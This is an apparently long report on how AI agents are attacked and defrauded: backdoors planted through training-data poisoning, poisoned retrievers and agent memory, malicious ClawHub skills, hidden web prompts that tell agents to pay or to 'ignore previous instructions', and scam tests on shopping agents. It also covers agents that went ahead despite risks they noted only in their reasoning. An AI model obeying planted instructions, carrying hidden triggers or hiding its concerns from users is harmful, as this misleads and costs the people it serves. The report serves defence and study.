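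The team chose gibberish, a narrow test behaviour, partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They therefore did not find out whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that a model receives before release. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

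*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses part of this gap. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining collection, then used clean data to turn the resulting models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a folder path, which might already be on the victim's machine. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

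| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary folder path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The clean training did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the backdoor. But these results took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run that used the rare string. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective folder path with so few documents. The well-known figure of 250 documents is therefore for making a model produce gibberish, and the number needed to make a large agent do serious harm is unknown.

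Attackers could also plant such poison by infiltrating the contractors that developers often buy fine-tuning data from. Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents at work, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes how an attacker can corrupt those recordings by poisoning the environment in which the agents operate. The poison lasts as long as the model is in use, and perhaps longer if someone builds another model from it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which backdoors in agents survived further fine-tuning on trustworthy data.

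The developer has the best chance of noticing poisoning, because only the developer can inspect the training data. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender examines the data and the model. It also argues that attackers find it harder to get chosen pages into a training set than to write enough of them. Hu and colleagues are less optimistic about filtering, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. The agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger was, so the check needs no knowledge of the backdoor.

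### Documents the agent looks up

Many agents search a collection of documents before they answer. A company's support agent might search its help pages and past customer complaints, and the harness then adds the closest matches to the model's input. Anyone who can add to the collection can poison it, including employees, suppliers, and customers whose complaints are stored there.

A poisoned document stays in the collection until someone removes it, but it affects only the tasks for which the search selects it. A false refund policy could go unnoticed until a customer asks about refunds. Whoever maintains the collection could find it by reviewing new entries. The customer sees only the agent's answer and is unlikely to notice the error unless the agent names its source.

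Cleaning the documents does not help if the retriever, the component that selects them, is poisoned. A retriever is often a trained model, so it can have a backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested ways to clean a retriever that worked well on normal queries and badly on those containing a trigger. Further training on 27,500 clean examples still left a large gap in performance between the two kinds of query. Another defence planted a second, harmless backdoor and then trained the retriever to forget it, in the hope of removing the attacker's backdoor as well. This completely removed the harmless backdoor but not the attacker's. An operator who downloads a ready-made retriever therefore depends on its maker, much as they depend on the maker of the language model.

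### The agent's own memory and settings

A self-hosted agent usually keeps its memory, standing instructions and settings in files on the operator's machine. To remember anything, it needs permission to change at least some of these files. If the agent is hijacked, it can use the same permission to save an attacker's instructions there. It will then load those instructions in later sessions, long after the original web page or message is gone.

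Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, call this a self-state attack and ask how far an operating system can defend against it. The attacker needs no access to the machine and only has to hijack the agent once, through something it reads. The operating system then has little basis for telling a poisoned memory from a useful one, because both can arrive in the same file, from the same user account, through the same kind of write.

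The researchers built a simple agent modelled on OpenClaw and ran it on Linux, where it did coding, research, system operations and general assistance. They catalogued 23 kinds of attack by the type of file, the type of change and its size, then carried out 55 attack runs. In 35, the model itself made the harmful change after reading planted content. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly, using the agent's permissions. The study counted only successful attacks, so its results do not measure how often such attacks succeed.

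The team first tried to prevent changes to the agent's main memory file. Ordinary read-only settings blocked only some kinds of change. Three stronger controls blocked all six kinds the team tried, but also blocked an update that the operator had approved. An operator can lock an agent's memory completely, but the agent then no longer learns.

Detection involved a similar trade-off. The team compared detectors on the attacks and on 60 ordinary runs.

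| Detector | Attacks detected | Ordinary runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, which compares files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco, which applies rules to system activity | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Statistical model of normal writes for each type of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

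STIDE caught every attack but raised an alarm almost every time the agent did anything, so its alarms are nearly worthless. AIDE detected changes but could not distinguish harmful ones from legitimate ones, and its 32 false alarms came from the 32 ordinary runs in which the agent legitimately updated its own files. The last two detectors raised fewer false alarms but could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. The decision tree caught about a quarter of all 55. The exact rates might differ for another agent, since the ordinary runs came from only 20 scenarios.

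Recovery from backups worked better. Backups under a separate account survived an attack that destroyed the backups within the agent's reach, and they restored the files after all eight attacks tested. The operator still has to know when the poisoning happened, because a recent backup may include the poison and an older one loses whatever the agent has legitimately learned since. Chen and colleagues suggest treating each update to memory or settings as a separate security decision, for example by sending it through a trusted program that the agent cannot alter.

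Poison of this kind lasts until someone deletes it or restores an older copy. On a private machine, the operator may be the only person able to notice it. If they never open the agent's files, they would have to infer the problem from how the agent behaves, and a slight preference for one supplier's products would be hard to spot.

### Installed skills and tools

A skill is an add-on that equips an agent for a particular job, such as summarizing videos. It is mostly a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. A tool also comes with a written description of what it does and when to use it. The harness puts these texts into the model's input, and the agent is supposed to follow them.

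An attacker can exploit this by poisoning a tool's description. A calendar tool's description, for instance, might include an instruction to share every appointment with a stranger. The calendar could still work perfectly, so the operator would have no reason to read the description. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, calls such an agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its legitimate access on behalf of the wrong person.

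*SkillGate* (2026) contrasts malicious skills, which the harness loads persistently, with injected text, which is present only during a single task. A malicious skill remains until the operator removes it, and any software it installed can remain after that. According to Unit 42, installing a skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, because nothing separates the skill from the agent's own authority.

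Attackers used this route on a large scale in early 2026. OpenClaw's users share skills through a public store called ClawHub. At the time, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing there required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills in the store with the help of an OpenClaw agent and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

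The attackers disguised their skills as tools users were likely to want. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 automatic updaters and 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's own software. The instructions looked professional but required the user to install another program first, which was malware that could steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. One of the six skills outside the campaign, a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an attacker.

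By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a store that had grown to more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the store had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Other investigators reported higher figures. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed. The investigators examined the store at different times, and all of them sell security products. None of these figures measures how many people the malware reached, and the store's download counts are unreliable because the attackers inflated them to make their skills look popular.

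Most of the malicious skills relied on ordinary deception. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 from ClawHub and found that 86.3% demanded a fake prerequisite. It describes the main pattern as conventional malware in a form that agents accept. *SoK* reports that 91% of malicious skills included prompt injections. These findings are compatible because the same instruction to install a program can deceive either a person or an agent. A model that resists injection offers no protection if the person follows the instruction. Two skills in *MalSkillBench* also rewrote the agent's description of its own purpose to include spreading itself, which shows that an installed skill can poison the agent's standing instructions too.

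ClawHub introduced automatic scanning within days of Koi's first report, according to *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, February 9, 2026). VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, now checks each skill. At first, the store approved skills that the service judged harmless, put warnings on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It also rescanned skills daily in case they changed. OpenClaw said this was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain English does not match any known virus signature.

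Scanning a skill also helps only if users receive the files that the scanner checked. In April, GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-42428* (2026) disclosed that OpenClaw could install add-ons from ClawHub without verifying that their files were intact.

The store added further checks in June, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (2026). Every skill now has a card stating who published it and what it does, and ClawHub verifies this information itself. Before publication, an AI agent weighs the results of three scanners and gives a verdict. OpenClaw reports that this process judged 206 of 67,453 skill versions malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those 206. SkillSpector, a new scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, had flagged only 14 of them, although it had flagged nearly half of all the versions. OpenClaw says this is because VirusTotal looks for malware,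 while SkillSpector looks for risky abilities, which many legitimate skills also have. The count of 206 is based on the store's own verdicts and excludes any malicious versions its checks missed.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined the store independently. Three scanners had each assessed 61,990 of the skills listed in June, and their results differed for 23,702 of them. Two people with experience in software security then reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Each scanner had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. The reviewers' standard was broader than malware, and Xiong and Zhang drew the sample from only 276 skills whose files they could match exactly. The percentages therefore do not measure how much malware gets through, and they apply to the individual scanners, not the store's combined verdict.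 But they show that a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

Users' reviews offer little help. Xiong and Zhang found that about 78% of listings had neither stars nor comments. They also found that 85% of the skills they could read showed signs of using sensitive abilities, such as running commands or handling credentials.

### Who carries each risk

Poisoned training data affects both platform users and self-hosting operators if they use the same model, because the backdoor it creates is in the model's parameters. A supplier can replace a hosted model for everyone at once, while operators of open-weight models have to install the repaired version themselves. Operators who download a version altered by a stranger take on a further risk, because the original developer never saw the added training data.

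Both groups also face the risk from documents, at least when they supply the documents themselves. A platform can scan a customer's files for hidden instructions, but it cannot tell whether the refund policy in them is genuine.

Hosted and self-hosted agents only partly share the risk to memory. The companies in Microsoft's study tried to influence the memories of hosted assistants, so platform users are clearly exposed. But a platform can search for the same planted sentence across many accounts and keep settings and backups where the agent cannot reach them. The operator of a self-hosted agent has to arrange these protections alone.

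Installed skills leave self-hosting operators most exposed. A public store may inspect a skill before publishing it, but it does not monitor what the skill does on the operator's computer. A platform's customers can also install something harmful, particularly from outside its reviewed directory, but the platform's isolation limits the damage. The malware in ClawHavoc ran on people's own computers, where they kept their passwords and wallets.

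## Fraud in which the agent is the victim

In fraud against an agent, a criminal makes false claims that lead the agent to give up money, goods or credentials while it still tries to serve its operator. An indirect prompt injection replaces the operator's instructions with the attacker's, whereas fraud misleads the agent about the facts without changing its instructions.

An attack on an agent is fraud, rather than prompt injection, if the agent's action would have served the operator had everything the attacker wrote been true. Suppose an agent has to buy a kettle and pays on a site that imitates a well-known shop, and nothing arrives. This is fraud, because the operator would have wanted the purchase if the shop had been real. A false review that praises a bad kettle is fraud for the same reason. But if the review also includes an instruction for AI readers to buy that kettle whatever else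 they find, that instruction is an injection, because it is meant to override the operator's wishes even if the praise is true.

If a seller's page adds an $8 charge to "activate" an order for a kettle, the agent has to judge whether the seller is honest and whether the operator's request to buy a kettle covers a charge the operator never mentioned. Even if the charge is genuine, some operators would want the agent to pay it and others would want it to stop and ask.

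Filters for hostile commands and checks that an action matches the user's request can miss a fake shop, just as they can miss a slanted product review. Stopping the fraud usually requires information from outside the page, such as the real shop's address or the normal price of a kettle.

### AI browsers and old scams

The best-known early tests come from Guardio, a company that sells a browser extension for catching scams. Its *Scamlexity* (2025) describes tests of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The researchers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the browser to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio does not report how many runs ended each way, so the test does not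 show how often this failure happens.

The researchers also sent an email made to look like it was from an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. It came from a newly created address at an unrelated mail service and linked to a real phishing page, which criminals had been running for several days. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link. It then prompted the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. The user still had a chance to stop, but because Comet had handled the email and the link, they never saw the suspicious address. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet entered the username and password itself, which goes further than Guardio's own account.

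A third test combined fraud with injection. Hidden text on a page claimed that AI agents could solve its captcha, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, for their users. Comet clicked a button, which downloaded a harmless file. In a later Guardio test, researchers got Comet to fall for a phishing scam in under four minutes by exploiting its tendency to reason about its actions, according to NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*.

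### Newer models on rebuilt scam sites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer models fall for scams. Real scam sites disappear quickly, and an agent tested on a live one might send money to criminals, so the study used working local copies of 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages. It also included 53 legitimate sites, built in the same way, to identify agents that avoid scams only by refusing to do anything.

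In each test, the agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental. The site always displayed a sign of fraud before the final step. In one rental, for example, a $150 deposit went to a private individual and did not count towards the rent. The researchers counted the agent as deceived if it took the final step, even if it warned the user afterwards. In a separate test, they asked the same models whether each site was legitimate or a scam.

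| Model | Fell for the scam | Stopped and warned the user | Recognised the scam when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% |

When asked directly, the models recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them as fraudulent. The question invites suspicion, so this does not prove that they had noticed the fraud while working. But in 45% of the runs in which an agent fell for a scam, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead, often only in its reasoning, where a user who reads just the replies would not see it.

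Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions about whether to proceed.

The agents protected secrets much better than money. They fell for 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When the user's instructions included a password or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it. This may be because safety training focuses more on guarding passwords than on spotting bad bargains.

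In tests on three of the models, a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut the share of scams that succeeded by 24 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect. Two models also had permission to consult other websites, where they could have checked the seller, but neither did so in 100 runs.

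These rates may not match those on the open web. For about half the scam sites, the researchers added the warning sign themselves because the surviving copy had none. Many fake shops look normal until the goods fail to arrive, and an agent would be less likely to detect those. The tests also included no human shoppers, so they do not show whether agents are easier to cheat than people. Most of the models were their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, and the strongest models might do better.

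Browser warnings provide only partial protection. Google's list of dangerous sites, which was active in Comet, blocked neither Guardio's fake shop nor the phishing page. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the list flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days.

### Agents that buy from other agents

An agent may also deal with a seller's agent, which can answer questions and make offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this. AI assistants bought on behalf of customers from AI agents that represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

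The researchers scored each purchase with the formula U = V × F − P. U is the customer's benefit, V is the value of meeting the customer's need, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If tacos cost $10 on average, a customer who wants tacos and outdoor seating gains $10 by paying that price at a restaurant that has both, but loses $10 if the restaurant has no outdoor seating.

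Some businesses in the experiment used dishonest descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and injections that told the customer's agent whom to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the false claims, though a strongly worded injection had some effect on Gemini. Injections often made GPT-4o and two small open-weight models send every payment to the dishonest business. The two small models also bought more from businesses that used fake credentials and reviews.

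Even agents that resisted false claims could be careless buyers. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time, while third offers almost never succeeded. Sonnet 4.5 had one of the strongest biases and in some conditions always took the first offer. A dishonest seller could exploit this by replying faster than its competitors. Customers' total benefit also fell when the number of search results rose from three to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with the older Claude Sonnet 4.

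All these models are now more than a year old. Agents in the simulated market also had no way to learn from past purchases, so a dishonest business could not lose customers by disappointing them.

### Agents that run a shop

An agent that sells goods can also lose money and stock. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the messaging service Slack. The employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give away goods, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost, and the shop lost money overall.

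Much of this was not fraud, since a customer who asks for a discount has made no false claim. But it showed that the agent was eager to please, which a fraudster could exploit. Anthropic suspects that this eagerness comes from training models to be helpful.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

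Anthropic credits the procedures more than the chief executive agent, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them.

False claims still worked in the second phase. An employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper then confused the name with the job and announced that a member of staff had won the post. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system in their newsroom, the agents accepted a forged document in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's powers, and the shop gave its stock away. Throughout, Anthropic required the agent to ask a human to make each purchase. Andon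 Labs has since given agents wider responsibilities at a real shop and a café, where they also recruit staff, according to Fortune (2026).

Project Vend was one business with unusually mischievous customers. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), built by Alibaba's Qwen team, offers a more controlled comparison. Each of 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year, five times. Of the 576 suppliers available to each model, 152 cheated, for example by inflating prices, sending defective goods or delivering less than the model had paid for.

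Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.12% of its order spending to these suppliers, the smallest share of any model. Claude Fable 5 lost 3.46%, GPT-5.6 Sol 18.48% and Qwen3.5-Plus 20.11%. GPT-5.6 Sol still made the most money, ending the year with about 14 times its starting capital. An operator who looked only at profits would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Results varied widely between runs of the same model, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

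Most agreements with dishonest suppliers were repeat deals for the same item. The simulation did not identify which supplier had sent a faulty batch, so the agent had to work this out from its own records. Few agents seem to have done so. For 17 of the 18 models, dishonest suppliers accounted for a larger share of deals late in the year than early on. The agents were much better at avoiding membership fees, which they paid only three times in the whole study.

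### The payment requests of July 2026

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported real websites containing text hidden from human visitors and aimed at AI agents that can make payments. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes one that posed as documentation for a programming library. Its hidden text told agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and it offered the same worthless key to human programmers. Zscaler also found ten code repositories from the same source that linked to similar sites.

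This attack resembles both injection and fraud. The attacker hid the text, as in an injection, but an agent that believed the claim would have paid to finish its operator's task. A second site imitated DeBank, a tool for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text was more clearly an injection, with commands for models to ignore their previous instructions and rank the site first.

Zscaler tested the first site on agents built with 26 models. Agents built with four of the models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models. The agents had no spending limit and the money was not real. The results come from Zscaler's own sealed test environment, though the company describes them as evidence of "measurable real-world impact".

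No agent is confirmed to have lost money to these sites. SC Media reported that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. The wallet would not show card payments, so losses remain possible. An entry in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless describes the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". The entry is labelled as AI-written and cites Zscaler, whose report documents no such losses.

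The fake DeBank site misled GPT-5.4 in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. It misled none of the 26 models when Zscaler also gave them the official site for comparison. A platform could supply official sites for well-known businesses, but probably not for every small shop.

### Why an agent's payments are hard to protect

When an agent makes a payment, the seller and the agent each have little proof of the other's identity. A seller who receives valid card details cannot easily tell whether they came from the cardholder, the cardholder's agent or a hijacked agent. The agent sees a web page or a wallet address, and neither proves who will receive the money.

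Even perfect proof of identity would not prevent every loss. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, describe a seller with the correct website and payment address who delivers a real service but charges 30% more than its listed price. Their benchmark covers 20 kinds of fraud and misuse and is based partly on records from their company, Gordon AI, which works on payments by agents. Their detectors did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds. The detectors flagged only 3% of overcharging cases, compared with 6.5% of honest sessions, because honest prices also vary. None could identify a seller who charged full price for a cheaper version of the service. The company's records are limited, covering only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments.

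The payments in those records were also irreversible once settled, because they used x402, a system in which the buyer pays before receiving anything. A demand for advance payment is therefore normal and gives no warning of fraud. In the newer checkout systems that Srivastava and Paul compare with x402, the buyer authorises a payment before any money moves, so a seller who tries to collect before delivery stands out.

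Agents can also make many payments too small to be worth a person's review. The median payment in Gordon AI's records was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul estimate that having a person review one would cost about $1, or 143 times as much. A platform can ask the user to approve each purchase, as Claude Duet does, but nobody would do this for thousands of payments of less than a cent each.

Spending limits are cheaper, but attackers can adapt to them. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the sites found in July may have requested small amounts to stay below agents' usual limits. An agent limited to $5 per payment can still lose $500 over 100 payments, so the operator also needs an overall budget.

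It is often unclear who should bear the loss when an agent pays a fraudster. The owner of a stolen card can say that they did not authorise the thief's payment, but an agent uses a card that its operator gave it for making purchases. An operator who wanted to buy a kettle, for example, did not want to pay a criminal. They might blame the model's developer, the supplier of the harness or the platform, but each could answer that the agent did what the operator asked.

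Some new payment systems record what the person authorised, to help settle part of this dispute. Google developed one with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses "mandates", which are digitally signed permissions, so later changes can be detected. A mandate to buy one kettle for up to $40 could show that an additional $8 charge went beyond the operator's permission. It would not help if a fake shop charged $35 for the kettle, because the payment would match the mandate. Card networks have also begun to write rules for purchases by agents, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

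Card networks and banks offer protections that do not depend on the agent's judgment. A cardholder can usually dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, and the network has a procedure for recovering the money from the seller's side. Banks can block unusual payments and freeze a card. Srivastava and Paul point out that the advantage of card fraud systems comes more from payment histories across many merchants than from their algorithms. No single operator could collect such a history. Platforms can add approval screens and limits on what an agent may buy.

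A self-hosted agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet usually has none of these protections. Anyone who controls the wallet's secret key can spend from it, including a hijacked agent, and there is normally no bank to dispute the payment with. The operator can limit losses by keeping only a small balance in the wallet and restricting whom the agent may pay, but these measures don't recover stolen funds.

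Protection against fraud depends as much on the payment method as on where the agent runs. An independent operator who gives an agent a low-limit card instead of a wallet keeps the bank's monitoring and the right to dispute a charge without using a large platform. This works only where sellers accept cards, and card fees make payments of less than a cent impractical.

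## What happened when self-hosted agents were put on the open internet

Most measurements of attacks on agents come from tests in which researchers chose the agent, the attacker's goal and what counted as success. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people run on their own computers, provides evidence from ordinary use. It became popular before its developers or users had worked out how to secure it.

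### OpenClaw's rise

Peter Steinberger, a developer in Vienna, released the program in November 2025 as a personal assistant for jobs such as managing calendars and summarizing email. *Agents Unleashed* lists its earlier names as WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. A post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, made it famous in late January 2026. Steinberger gave the program its current name on January 29, according to the security company Tenable.

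OpenClaw connects a model the operator chooses to chat services such as WhatsApp and Signal, and it can handle email, browse the web and run programs. By default, the harness prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, so the agent can act even when nobody has written to it. It keeps its memory in plain text files on the operator's machine. Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger presented this as an alternative to locking personal data in a corporate cloud.

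*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of six OpenClaw agents, notes that an agent installed on a personal computer can by default access all the files, credentials and services there. Such an agent has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" as soon as it starts reading email. Operators can run it inside a virtual machine with a strict firewall, but James Wilson, a technology editor interviewed by Krebs on Security (2026), had the impression that many people just ran it on their laptops, though nobody seems to have counted.

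By mid-February the project had 200,000 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to bookmark projects they like. The company AI.com had bought a Super Bowl advertisement and was promising an easy, secure version, but Willison (2026) found that visitors could only reserve a name. On February 15, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a foundation would take over OpenClaw with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

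The foundation is now an American non-profit with full-time staff. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. According to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation, Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions while leading a team at OpenAI, and Microsoft has built a business product on OpenClaw's code. The best-known alternative to the large platforms therefore relies on several of them for money, staff time and security testing.

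### Open control pages, flaws and repairs

Some of OpenClaw's early security problems came from how people installed it. Operators manage the agent through a web page that only they should be able to reach. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, did a quick search and found hundreds of these pages open to the internet. Krebs on Security reported that he warned on X that a visitor to a badly configured page could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages. The visitor could also message the operator's contacts as the operator, or change what the operator saw.

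OpenClaw's code also had flaws. An early one let an attacker take over an operator's computer if the operator visited a hostile web page. The security company Adversa AI rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Keeping the control page off the internet did not help, because the attack went through the operator's browser. In April 2026, researchers at the security company Cyera disclosed four more flaws, one of which let an attacker write files outside the agent's sandbox. OpenClaw's maintainers have since fixed all four. Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) counts about 245,000 publicly reachable servers. Its headline calls all four flaws critical, but the article rates at least one of them as "high".

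The maintainers had far more reports than they could easily check. Between January 10 and April 30, people filed 1,309 security reports on GitHub. OpenClaw says in a post about its security work that the project published 535 as real and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Many rejected reports described the agent doing what its makers intended, such as running commands. The real flaws included authentication mistakes, ways to escape the sandbox, and errors in how the agent asked for approval.

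These figures depend on what the project counts as a flaw. OpenClaw's security policy assumes one trusted person per agent, so the maintainers can reject a report about a danger that arises only when people share an agent. That is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but an operator who has shared an agent with colleagues may still be in danger from behaviour the project classed as expected.

An outside audit found fewer and less serious problems than the number of reports might suggest. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws and rated two as high severity, 16 as medium and six as low. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own account, the project has fixed every flaw that needed action. One recurring fault was that permissions did not carry over correctly when a request took several steps. The audit was part of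 Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which security engineers check findings and help maintainers write fixes. OpenAI also funds the foundation, but the engineers were there to help fix flaws, so they had little reason to hide them.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, addressed the open control pages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the setup program stops any network installation that would lack authentication. The release also lets several people share an agent, but its developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register, adds that a new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default and that the agent stores secrets unencrypted. A careful operator can therefore run OpenClaw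 much more safely than in January, but one who keeps the defaults gets only part of the benefit.

OpenClaw is still being developed. The notes for its October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), announce full backups, which operators need if an attacker poisons an agent's memory. But an OpenClaw server that nobody updates keeps its old flaws.

### Moltbook, a forum for agents

Moltbook is a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026, just as OpenClaw was becoming popular. In less than a week it reported more than 1.5 million registered agents and over 100,000 messages posted by them. According to Krebs on Security, agents there founded a religion with a giant lobster as its figurehead. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

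The number of registered agents made the site look much bigger than it was. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, or roughly 88 agents per person. This average means little, because the site had no limit on registrations and one person with a short script could have created a million accounts. If the total number of messages was close to 100,000, more than nine in ten accounts had never posted.

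Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a missing access rule let anyone read and change Moltbook's entire database. The Wiz team found the flaw within minutes of browsing the site, whose founder, Matt Schlicht, had said that AI wrote all of its code. The database held login credentials for all 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained credentials for other services. Anyone with an agent's credential could post as that agent.

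Editing posts was potentially more harmful than reading them, because an attacker could have put an indirect prompt injection in front of every agent that read a popular post. Wiz tested whether it could edit posts by replacing the text of one with a notice about the test. The site's first repair protected the credentials but left the posts editable. Further repairs closed the remaining gaps a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Wiz reports no victims, but O'Reilly had found the same fault independently, so others could have found it too.

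The documented scams from this period were aimed at people. When Steinberger changed the project's name after a trademark notice from Anthropic, fraudsters seized his old account names within about ten seconds and used them to promote a fake cryptocurrency token. The token's value rose to $16 million, according to the cryptocurrency news site Rekt News, but that figure doesn't measure buyers' losses. Fake Clawdbot extensions for a popular code editor installed malware, according to Tenable, and the malicious skills on ClawHub also relied on public interest in the project. Okta's *Agents run amok* warns that a criminal could have taken over a popular Moltbook agent to promote cryptocurrency fraud, but it doesn't report that this happened.

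### What Moltbook's posts can and cannot show

Moltbook had no way to check that a poster was an AI, which weakens the case for treating its posts as evidence of what agents do when left alone, as some readers did. A person could publish as an agent by sending the site an ordinary web request, and for a time anyone could also rewrite others' posts. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

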